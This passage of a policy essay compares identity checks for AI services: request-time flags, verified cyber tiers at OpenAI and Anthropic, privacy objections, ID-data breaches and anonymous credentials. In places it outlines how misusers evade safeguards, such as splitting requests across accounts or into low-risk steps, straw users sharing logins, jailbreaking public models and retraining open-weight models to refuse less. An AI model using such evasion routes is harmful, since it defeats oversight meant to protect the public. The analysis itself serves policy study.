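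The disadvantage is that the check comes late. A service that asks for ID after the tenth suspicious request has already answered some or all of the first nine. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts so that no account reaches the threshold. OpenAI concedes that people may get some help by splitting a complex campaign into steps that it classes as low-risk.

A restriction based on history can also affect unrelated work. In June, OpenAI said that a high volume of risky requests could lead to extra checks on everything an account sent to certain models. Activity in Codex could also affect ChatGPT once the system reached both products. A penetration tester might wait longer for help with a cover letter because of an exploit she tested that morning.

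### Interrupted work

A request-time check tends to come when the user is busy. The penetration tester from earlier could have shown her licence at leisure at signup, but now she has to find it, take a selfie and perhaps wait for a decision while a client's server remains untested. Anthropic took a few days to approve Helton. An automated agent running overnight might stop altogether because nobody is awake to verify their identity.

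Rerouting is less disruptive than a refusal because she can continue with a weaker model while she applies, although that model may be unable to do the part of the job that triggered the flag. A signup check would not have prevented the interruption, because she would still have had to show the client's permission. But if she does this work every week, it is better to let her apply before she starts, as a verified tier is meant to allow. Request-time checks make more sense for people who rarely ask for anything sensitive and could not have known that they would need approval.

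### Unexplained flags

A user can correct a mistake more easily if they know what it was. A software developer describes in the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* using Codex to build a tool for exporting customers' account records from the developer's own platform. Codex wrote the code without objection. About a day later, OpenAI sent a warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed, but OpenAI upheld the warning without saying which prompt had caused it or which part of the policy applied. Someone replying on the forum later called clearer explanations "useful feedback" but gave no timeline for providing them.

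This is one person's account, and the warning may have had a cause the developer did not mention. Still, it is not clear that an ID check would have helped, because the developer's identity does not seem to have been in doubt.

Companies have a reason to say little, since a precise explanation would also teach an attacker how to avoid the next flag. NIST similarly warns that a detailed reason for a failed ID check could help a fraudster. As a partial explanation, Wybitul would have the service name the verification that unlocks an answer, which reveals the category but not the exact trigger. Anthropic moved toward this kind of disclosure in June 2026, after a backlash over hidden downgrades in its Fable 5 model. It told Fortune (2026) that requests flagged under its safeguards on developing frontier language models would now visibly fall back to another model, and that API users would receive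 a reason for a refusal.

Between June and the end of July, OpenAI shortened its public guidance on extra checks, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. The guidance no longer explained that a history of risky requests could affect a whole account, or that Trusted Access might help. The practice may not have changed, but confused users had less information about it.

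### Self-censorship

People who fear that a question could lead to an ID check may decide not to ask it. A patient might avoid questions about a virus, or a programmer might stop using the model for anything involving passwords. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI services. The developer who received the cyber abuse warning was unsure how to continue using Codex for ordinary work and asked whether others had changed how they wrote prompts. Vaughan advises developers to state their defensive purpose first and to use a weaker model for security reviews. These responses involve changing how people use the model more than avoiding questions, but an attacker could easily claim a defensive purpose too.

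Supporters of request-time checks can fairly reply that a signup check creates a greater privacy risk, because it attaches a name to every conversation from the first day. With request-time checks, most people never give a name. However, the fear of being identified may then be concentrated on medicine, security and other subjects where asking privately can be especially valuable, and users cannot tell exactly which requests will trigger a check.

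Verifying a user even once can also link their name to any earlier conversations the service has kept. Wybitul recognises the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that let a provider study usage without exposing individual users. A service could go further and store the result of the check separately from the conversations, so that its systems can confirm an account has passed without showing staff whose it is. That would reassure honest users, but the check would deter people only if investigators could still reconnect the two records.

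## The case for a verified tier that users apply for in advance

Supporters of a verified tier would leave most of a service open to anyone and reserve its most dangerous capabilities for people who qualify in advance. This spares most users from verification, since they will never want to write an exploit. It also gives reviewers time to look at evidence that would be hard to produce mid-conversation, such as a professional certificate or a client's reference.

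Some of the most developed examples are in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic both run tiered programmes for security professionals. They reorganised these programmes in the second half of 2026.

### Why defenders should get more access

Developers usually restrict a capability because attackers could misuse it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, objects that they often don't ask whether defenders could use the same capability safely. It recommends "differential access", or shaping who can use an AI system's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Restrictions alone cannot keep attackers out indefinitely, because attackers can use freely downloadable models that are only slightly behind the best ones, steal a model, or build their own if they work for a capable state. If developers have meanwhile denied everyone access, defenders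 must face AI-assisted attacks without similar help, which the report calls an "offensive overhang".

The amount of vetting depends on what the model can do. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model is rated by its highest score in any area, so one that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another would be treated as a 5. Developers would promote the weaker models widely and give only a few defenders access to the most dangerous ones. A verified tier belongs in the middle of this range, which the paper calls "manage access".

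The report gives an example with three levels of access:

- Makers of operating systems and major security products get the full model with minimal safeguards.
- Smaller security companies and independent researchers can write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a named target.
- Everyone else gets the ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use requests.

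One of the report's schemes is for independent researchers, potentially tens of thousands of them. They would complete a KYC process at signup and authenticate again whenever they wanted to use the advanced features, so the slow part of the check would happen in advance and only a quick confirmation would interrupt their work. The report also suggests that governments offer developers legal protection for running such a scheme, since fear of liability might otherwise make them too cautious.

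OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The first of its three principles, "democratized access", is to make the tools as widely available as possible and use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, to decide who gets the advanced ones. The second is to release systems gradually and learn from their use, and the third is to support defenders through grants and security tools. OpenAI adds that it would be neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

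A week earlier, Anthropic had taken a more restrictive approach, giving about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's first principle is hard to follow. A passport is an objective criterion, but it does not show that its owner is a defender. Somebody usually has to judge evidence that does show this, such as a record of past work. Both companies have relied more on such judgement as their models have become more capable.

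### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI introduced its first, simple identity check for developers, called Verified Organization, in April 2025. To use some advanced models through its API, an organisation had to supply a government ID from a supported country. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that the check was a "baby step" and spoke of "a false sense of security".

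Under the 90-day rule, one willing person could have verified about four organisations a year. OpenAI has since tightened the limit to one account or organisation per person, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. The new limit hinders resellers, who need a new person for every account, but it could also inconvenience an honest consultant who manages accounts for two small companies.

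OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with an automated identity check for individuals and a separate route for organisations. In April it added higher tiers. Members of the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed in May. In its example, a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With standard access, the system flags the chat or the model offers a safer alternative, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit. If the user then asks to run the exploit against a live server, the model declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to do so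 and tests it on a local copy. The basic Trusted Access tier therefore helped users demonstrate a flaw but not attack a real system, even an authorised one.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for most defensive work, such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red is for advanced work, including authorised penetration tests, and comes with specialised cyber models.

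Blue and Red access differ greatly for advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in testing, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The test covered only advanced requests, so Blue probably makes more difference to everyday defensive work. But someone whose job consists of advanced requests would gain little from Blue.

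Individuals cannot currently apply for Red. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, it was accepting Red applications only from organisations, although some individuals had access as an exception. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models. An independent researcher with Blue therefore faces the same safeguards on OpenAI's latest models as someone who has never shown an ID. Even organisations with Red need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

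Members of neither tier may resell the access or build it into a product for customers. Companies that want to serve customers can apply to a partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model and provides the service to the customer.

### Hardware keys and loss of access

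A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that the defenders who receive the most advanced capabilities will become valuable targets. OpenAI now requires individual members of Daybreak to own a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential that cannot be copied. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which connects a real person to the account, from the key, which protects the account each time that person logs in.

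OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026, then extended it to 1 October for existing individual members. The key must meet FIDO2, a current industry standard, and a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Members also need a second secure way to sign in. Organisations follow a separate process.

A physical security key protects well against phishing, because a criminal who tricks a member into revealing a password still lacks the key. It does less to stop a straw user, who can hand over the key along with the password. A straw user selling one login to 100 people would find the key harder to share, but could still collect their requests and submit them personally.

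Members can lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI may withdraw individual approval if a member turns off the required security settings or no longer has a qualifying key or an eligible paid plan. Fixing the problem does not automatically restore access. After a security lapse, the member has to verify their identity again and reapply, and OpenAI does not promise to approve them.

OpenAI also withdrew access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised, but asked the people affected to reapply under the current rules. Someone who has planned their work around a verified tier can therefore still lose access unexpectedly.

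### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, before releasing a similar one to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). It did this so that organisations that secure critical software could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar scheme for "keystone defenders", whose products protect many other people. In Project Glasswing, each organisation's importance mattered far more than the identity of individual employees.

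Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The program originally had one level of access. In October, Anthropic replaced this with three levels and added Mythos models to all of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company said defenders need another way to do cyber work because the safeguards on its generally available models block most of it.

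The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. It is the only tier open to individuals. Individual applicants show a photo ID and may have to take a selfie, while organisations supply a legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

The middle tier, Red Team Access, covers penetration testing and exploit development. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the evidence depends on who is applying:

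- A company's own testing team must document its security programme, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that somebody with authority approves each test, and supply certifications, published work or a redacted report.
- A testing firm can qualify with a single strong item, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue.
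- A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from its client work.

The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. They must show that they have permission for this testing and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The company moved existing Glasswing members to this tier without making them seek approval again for current models.

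Anthropic may reject a qualified team for reasons that better evidence of skill would not resolve. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

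Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps its safeguards for biology. Joining the tier would therefore not help a virologist's research, and Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to give verified scientists access to dual-use biology would need a separate programme.

Members give up some privacy to get fewer refusals, because they must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep that exemption. Anthropic says it will later let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

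### How the programmes compare

All of these programmes check applicants before unlocking a capability, but they differ in how much they ask for.

| Programme | Moment of check | Evidence | What it unlocks | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Before using certain models, features or programmes | Government ID, business records, or both | Those models or features, sometimes after further approval | One account or organisation per person |
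| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Before approval, and again after a security lapse | Identity check, intended use, paid plan, hardware key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Keep the plan and key; authorised internal work only |
| Daybreak Red | Before approval, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Details of the organisation, its abilities and its planned work | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on the newest general models | Authorised internal work only |
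| Defense Access | Before approval; target of two days | Individual or business verification, description of work, basic security controls | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability validation | Data retention; separate approval for client work |
| Red Team Access | Before approval; target of two weeks | The above, plus proof of offensive security work and stricter controls | Penetration testing, exploit development | The above, plus a limit of 75 users |
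| Specialized Access | Before approval; no target | The above, plus authority to test critical systems | Testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | As for Red Team Access, but with a limit of 25 users |

The main advantage of a verified tier over checks at signup or at a risky request is that it can check qualifications as well as identity. But when an organisation applies to Anthropic, the company verifies only the organisation and the person who submits the application. An administrator can then add colleagues without another application. In the two higher tiers, these colleagues must belong to the team named in the application, and the employer attests that it carries out background checks. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user. Anthropic therefore relies on employers to know their own staff, much as a bank relies on a corporate customer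 to decide who may make payments.

Approval also doesn't show that a particular job is legitimate. A certified tester at an accredited firm can still attack a system without permission. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that somebody authorises each test, but they make this general promise when they apply. The service still has to monitor individual requests, as both companies do.

### Whether people apply in time

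A tier that people must apply for in advance works best for those who know what they will need. A company that runs penetration tests every week can apply once and treat the review as a routine business task. Other people discover the programme only when a classifier blocks them. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. The researcher thinks the system worked properly, and a wait of a few hours is tolerable. But like Helton, the researcher applied only after being blocked, so the verified tier worked much like a slow request-time check.

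The wait is more serious when the work is urgent or advanced. Suppose a hospital discovers ransomware on a Friday evening and wants help analysing it. Defense Access covers this, but even a two-day review would come too late for the first night. For Red Team Access, Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks and says high demand is slowing reviews. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier receive it while they wait, which helps if that tier covers part of the job. Rejected applicants must wait seven days before reapplying.

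The programmes are also complicated, and people are unlikely to apply early for something they do not understand. Simon Willison, a software developer, found OpenAI's April announcement "difficult to follow" and had missed the original launch in February (Willison, 2026). OpenAI has since made the benefits vary by tier, model and product. An organisation using Anthropic's developer console can lose access in every workspace if it exceeds its user limit. *Asymmetry by Design* had already listed administrative complexity and delays for legitimate defenders among the drawbacks of managed access.

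One remedy is for the hospital, which may never have considered Daybreak, to hire a security company that already belongs to OpenAI's partner programme. A single review can then serve many customers who did not foresee an attack, provided they can afford the company's fees.

Another option is to give users a model's results without giving them control of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when users can direct a model themselves. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan an enterprise customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer cannot ask Mythos to turn one of those flaws into an attack. This seems a good answer for organisations that only want their software fixed, since they don't need to apply. It does not help a penetration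 tester, whose job is to show that an attack would succeed.

### Whom the reviewers favour

*Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that a tiered system could widen the gap between well-resourced defenders and the rest. Some of the organisations that most need protection, such as schools and water utilities, have little money or expertise. A large technology company can supply certificates, assign somebody to the application and meet the security requirements. The report gives such companies priority because they may also be able to put the capability to better use. To help poorer organisations, it proposes favouring applicants whose work protects others, including software suppliers and security contractors.

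A verified tier can fail the independent penetration tester from earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI could both verify her identity and still leave her unable to use their models for much of her job. As an individual, she can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. If she applies as a company, she needs an accreditation or similar proof in the company's name, because the alternative route requires two certified testers and she works alone. She would then need another approval for client work. OpenAI allows its members to test other people's systems with permission, but she cannot apply for Red as an individual.

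These requirements make it harder for criminal groups to apply through front companies. A group can register a company in an afternoon, but it would have to wait a year for the company to be a year old, and faking certified staff and a record of client work would take still more time and money. Genuine new firms and researchers without a public record also lack this history. Shortening the required history would admit more of these honest applicants, but would also make front companies easier to set up. Well-funded attackers may be able to meet the requirements in either case, so they are probably most useful against less patient groups.

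A separate problem is how much discretion reviewers should have. OpenAI promised objective criteria in April, but it now also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That may be a sensible way to allocate a dangerous capability, but it requires judging whose work matters, which is hard to reconcile with the company's refusal to pick winners. Anthropic tells applicants more about the evidence it wants, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

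Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take some of these decisions away from developers. They propose three tiers of AI systems, for learning, exploration and frontier work. The first tier would allow anonymous use, the second would add identity checks as capability rises, and the third would be open only to vetted organisations. A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these would apply, so a developer could not avoid restrictions on a powerful model by calling it educational.

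Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify the tiers. This would reduce a company's freedom to favour its best customers and would give rejected applicants a common standard to cite. But they write much more about classifying systems than about deciding whether to trust a particular applicant, which is the harder task. Anthropic's highest tier already involves a government, but a European power company might not want US officials to have a role in deciding how it tests its grid.

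### Membership and results

OpenAI said in April that it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures were plans, not a count of approved members. The clearest figure for Anthropic is the roughly 40 organisations that first received Mythos Preview. Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied to its current tiers, how many it has rejected, or how many members it has removed for misuse.

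Most published results describe what members can accomplish. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps says in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish tasks that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Anthropic (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found many vulnerabilities, but says this has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. These accounts support the claim that defenders benefit from stronger models, although the first comes from a customer OpenAI chose. They don't show that vetting keeps attackers out.

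OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the extra identification and professional information are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. Those safeguards also matter for the public model, because an attacker who can jailbreak it may not need to apply. Better evidence of how well vetting works would include the rate of confirmed misuse among members and the results of tests in which investigators posed as dishonest applicants.

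## The case for not asking for identity documents

With a verified tier, most users don't have to show identification, but those who apply still hand over a passport or driving licence. Some civil-liberties groups, privacy researchers and users object to collecting such documents at all. They argue that people ask fewer questions when they have to give their names, and that thieves and governments can obtain whatever a company stores. Another argument is that people determined to misuse AI can avoid the check by using a model that needs no account.

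Much of this criticism concerns laws that would require age checks for all chatbot users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, opposes the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that as first drafted would have required such checks. These arguments apply most directly to signup checks, but request-time checks and verified tiers collect the same documents.

### Questions people would rather ask anonymously

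People may not want their name on a record of what they ask a chatbot, such as whether a lump could be cancer, whether an expired visa means deportation, or how to leave a violent partner without being followed. Fight for the Future's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) warns that chatbots may overtake search engines as the main way people find information online, so an identity check on chatbots would cover much of what people look up. The campaign group expects people to censor themselves at best, and says that at worst governments could monitor them and retaliate against dissent.

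EFF lists people who already avoid services that demand identification, including activists, undocumented immigrants, transgender people and survivors of abuse. It also rejects the comparison with showing ID in a shop, where staff can glance at a licence and hand it back. EFF points out that uploading a licence may leave a lasting record of the visit.

A service may be able to identify a user without an ID check. A paying subscriber has usually given a card number and an email address, and may have named their employer or doctor in a conversation. An ID check adds little to what the service could already work out about this person. It reveals much more about someone who chose a free account and a throwaway email address because they wanted to discuss a sensitive subject.

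It is hard to say how many people would stop asking. EFF's *Congress Narrowed the GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* predicts that many "may simply forgo using these services". That is plausible, but neither group gives a figure. A good study would compare the share of medical, legal and political questions before and after a service introduced checks, with a similar service that had no checks as a control. It would also need to distinguish people who left from those who stayed but asked less. Anthropic already publishes each topic's share of Claude conversations, so it could probably do some of this without identifying anyone.

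Even a small deterrent effect could matter. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a service's 100 million users would attempt something seriously harmful. If a signup check put off only 1% of users, a million people would go without help, or 100 for every misuser. Whether the check is still justified depends on how much harm the misusers could have done, but supporters of universal checks need to account for the people put off.

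Identity checks can drive away legitimate customers. When Anthropic announced its checks, users worried that the company might store their documents and use them for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Anthropic denies using the data for anything but verification. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several developers object to giving facial biometrics to an outside company. One developer working alone on a start-up decided to line up alternatives to OpenAI, partly because of the check and partly for fear of a sudden ban. These complaints don't show how many customers would leave, and they come from people building products, who may react differently from a patient with an embarrassing question.

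### Stolen documents

In 2025, hackers broke into 5CA, which handled customer support for the chat platform Discord, and tried to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the breach may have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than two million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. They also got names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

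5CA had the photos because it used them to review appeals about users' ages. Better software will not entirely remove the need to keep such images. A service can delete a document as soon as an automated check succeeds, but if the check wrongly rejects someone, a human reviewer needs to see the document. A fairer appeals process therefore requires keeping at least some of the images for longer.

Promises about deletion can also be confusing. In February 2026, Discord said that its vendors deleted IDs "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation". Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, found that an archived version of Discord's help page had told some UK users that Persona, which also checks IDs for OpenAI and Anthropic, might keep their information for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive said the company deleted the data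 immediately. Researchers had also found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible online. The chief executive replied that the files were front-end code, which every user's device already receives, and that Persona did not consider them a major vulnerability.

A much larger breach, at IDScan, came to light in September 2026. The US company checks licences for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis dispensaries. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found a criminal website selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, and traced them to IDScan. The company's preliminary estimate was that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Repeat scans of the same person might account for some of the difference, but IDScan did not explain how it reached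 its figure. The hackers had access for at least five months.

IDScan kept the scans in its cloud so it could use them to verify later ones. The breach shows how much harm can follow when an identity company keeps what it scans, though it does not show that online checks are especially unsafe, because businesses had scanned these licences in person. The journalist Brian Krebs found his own licence for sale, with a timestamp from the day he rented a car, so the files could reveal where people had been as well as who they were. A security researcher told Krebs that the leak could endanger people fleeing domestic violence, who could still be recognised by their faces after moving house.

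People affected by the IDScan breach could easily have missed the company's notice. IDScan posted it on 4 September but told search engines not to index the page, according to Smalley (2026) in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*.

Governments can use legal process to obtain documents that a company has stored. Anthropic says it shares verification data only with its fraud-prevention partners and in response to valid legal processes. Once a document is deleted, it can't be stolen or handed over to a court, though a court could still ask for payment records and conversations. EFF objects that the original GUARD Act would have made deletion less useful by requiring companies to verify people again periodically, which would have meant either keeping the documents or collecting them repeatedly.

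Verifying only a few thousand security professionals puts far fewer people at risk, but a list of people with access to powerful hacking tools would itself interest thieves.

### Misusers who don't need an account

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own or rented computers, where the developer cannot see requests or ban anybody. A skilled user can also retrain the model to refuse less. If such a model can do what an attacker wants, an ID check on a commercial service only makes the attacker switch. Honest users who stay with the commercial service bear the rest of the burden.

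This argument is strongest for capabilities that open-weight models already have. *Asymmetry by Design*, the report on AI and cybersecurity, described those models as only slightly behind the best ones. An identity check on the newest capabilities may therefore give defenders some months, which could be enough to find and fix many flaws, but the check becomes harder to justify as open models catch up. A company that takes this argument seriously would review its checks regularly and drop those that no longer protect anything.

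The argument also works better for some misusers than for others. A criminal group can rent the necessary computers and adapt an open model, but an impulsive user probably won't. Switching to an open model wouldn't work for a reseller, whose customers are paying for access to the better one.

The argument from open-weight models also counts against safeguards that many critics of ID checks would prefer. If open-weight models make it pointless to ask a user's name before writing an exploit, they also make it fairly pointless to refuse everyone. The argument shows that any restriction on a hosted model has limited value, but not that checking identity is worse than the other restrictions.

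### Safeguards that don't require a name

A service can refuse the most dangerous requests no matter who makes them. Users then don't have to show identity documents, and an attacker gains nothing by stealing an identity. This works well for requests with almost no legitimate use, such as help with releasing a pathogen in a crowded station, but badly for dual-use requests, because the service also turns away people who would use the answer to protect others.

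A service can monitor accounts and restrict any whose pattern of requests looks dangerous, without knowing the user's name. OpenAI can do this with its identifiers for end users. If the service bans an account, however, the user can open another. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, since scanning every conversation for signs of trouble may reveal more about a person than their passport would.

A service can use payment and device signals to make a ban last, by checking whether a new account shares a card, phone or internet connection with a banned one. These checks are inexpensive to run and most users never notice them, but they are unreliable because a family may share a card and a reseller can buy prepaid cards in bulk. Users may not see them as more private than showing ID. The first complaint in the OpenAI forum thread was about having to add a payment method before verifying, even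 for customers who already had credit. Following a device across accounts is also a form of tracking, and people have less chance to refuse it than a request for ID.

Discord has tried to reduce its use of documents by combining some of these methods. It said in February 2026 that it could determine most users' ages from information it already had, and that others could take a video selfie that their own device would process. Avoiding documents is easier when checking for age than for misuse, because a service can often accept a rough guess that somebody is an adult.

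### Credentials that prove one fact

A service could instead ask a user to prove only the fact it needs, such as being over 18 or holding a professional licence. *Digital identity wallets* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes the parties involved. An issuer, such as a government office, gives the user a digital credential. The user, or holder, keeps it in an app on a phone. The service that requests the proof is the relying party.

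**Issuance.** The holder proves her identity to the issuer once. The issuer could simply sign a file listing her name, birth date and other facts, but then she would have to show the whole file for anyone to check the signature. So for each fact the issuer picks a random number, called a salt, and computes

h = H(salt, fact)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The issuer signs the list of codes and sends it to her phone along with the facts and salts.

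To prove that a user is over 18, her phone sends the signed list of codes, the statement "over 18" and the salt for that statement. The service computes the code from the statement and salt, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature. It learns nothing from the other codes, because it cannot test guesses about her name or address without their salts. Engineers call this selective disclosure.

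The weakness is that the signed list looks the same every time she uses it. Two services could compare their records and see that they had the same visitor, and an issuer that had kept a copy could identify her. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an over-18 credential, where the services and the issuer, or a thief who had breached both, could combine the records to build a profile of her. The issuer can give her a batch of single-use copies so that the services cannot match their records, but it could still recognise each copy if it kept a record.

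Anonymous credentials let a user prove her age without showing the signature on her credential. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the service she holds a validly signed credential containing "over 18" and reveals nothing else. The phone uses fresh random numbers each time, so nobody can match one proof with another. The cryptography company Partisia says the holder should remain untraceable even if the issuer and the service work together. The European Data Protection Supervisor says the technology is not new, but few systems use it so far.

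The issuer needs a way to cancel a credential if someone steals the holder's phone or a professional licence lapses. If each service asked the issuer whether a credential was still valid, the issuer would learn where the holder used it. The issuer can instead publish a list of cancelled credentials, but if services checked the list by serial number, they could again recognise the holder. With an anonymous credential, the holder's phone can prove that the credential is not on the list without revealing which credential it is. A simpler method is for the issuer to make credentials expire after a few days and renew only the valid ones.

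A personhood credential uses these techniques to prove a different fact, that the holder is one real person who has not already registered. Her phone combines a secret number in the credential with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym that is the same every time she visits that service but different at any other. The service can ban the pseudonym without knowing her name, and she cannot return with a new email address. This would give a service much of the protection against banned users and resellers that a signup check offers.

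| Fact proved | Possible issuer | Use for an AI service | What the service still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 18 | Government | Remove protections for teenagers | Who the user is |
| One person | Government or another trusted registrar | Limit each person to one account; make bans last | Who the user is, or what they intend |
| Certified security tester | Professional body | Allow some dual-use requests | Whether the client agreed to this test |

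The issuer of these credentials, rather than the AI service, still has to check documents, but it does not see the user's conversations. A personhood credential fails if someone can trick the issuer into registering them twice, or if a service accepts several issuers that do not compare their records. A straw user can also lend the phone to someone else, just as they could lend a password.

The biggest limitation of an anonymous credential is that it cannot identify a user who does harm. After an attack, the service can give investigators a pseudonym and the conversations. Designers could add a key that lets a court uncover the holder's identity, but whoever controlled that key could also identify other users, and critics of ID checks want nobody to have that power.

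A credential for a rare qualification protects a user's anonymity less than it seems to. If only 30 people in a country hold a certificate for testing power grids, a user who proves she has one reveals that she is one of those 30. Mentioning her client's location might then be enough to identify her.

### The EU digital identity wallet

The European Union is trying to put this kind of credential into general use through a digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. EU law requires each member state to offer one by 24 December 2026, but few will. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 countries had delivered. In December a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the launch was now likely in the first half of 2027 (Daily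 Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026).

One reason is that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements for the EU Digital Identity Wallet. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, was consulting on a draft certification scheme in April. Banks, telecoms companies and large online platforms are among those that will have to accept the wallet a year after the original deadline, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*.

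Privacy groups doubt that the wallet will be as private as the law intends. The regulation calls for techniques that prevent others from linking a person's transactions when a service doesn't need to know who the person is. But Partisia argues that the format in the technical rules is linkable. EDRi's *The eID Wallet still doesn’t deserve your full trust* (2026), from a network of European digital-rights groups, objected in March that the Commission's draft rules weakened the protections against tracking and made pseudonyms practically useless. It also objected that the registration certificates, which would help stop services from asking for more information than they need, had become optional. The Austrian group epicenter.works argued that technical rules cannot lawfully lower a standard set by the regulation. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that rights groups were still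 warning in September that the safeguards weren't ready.

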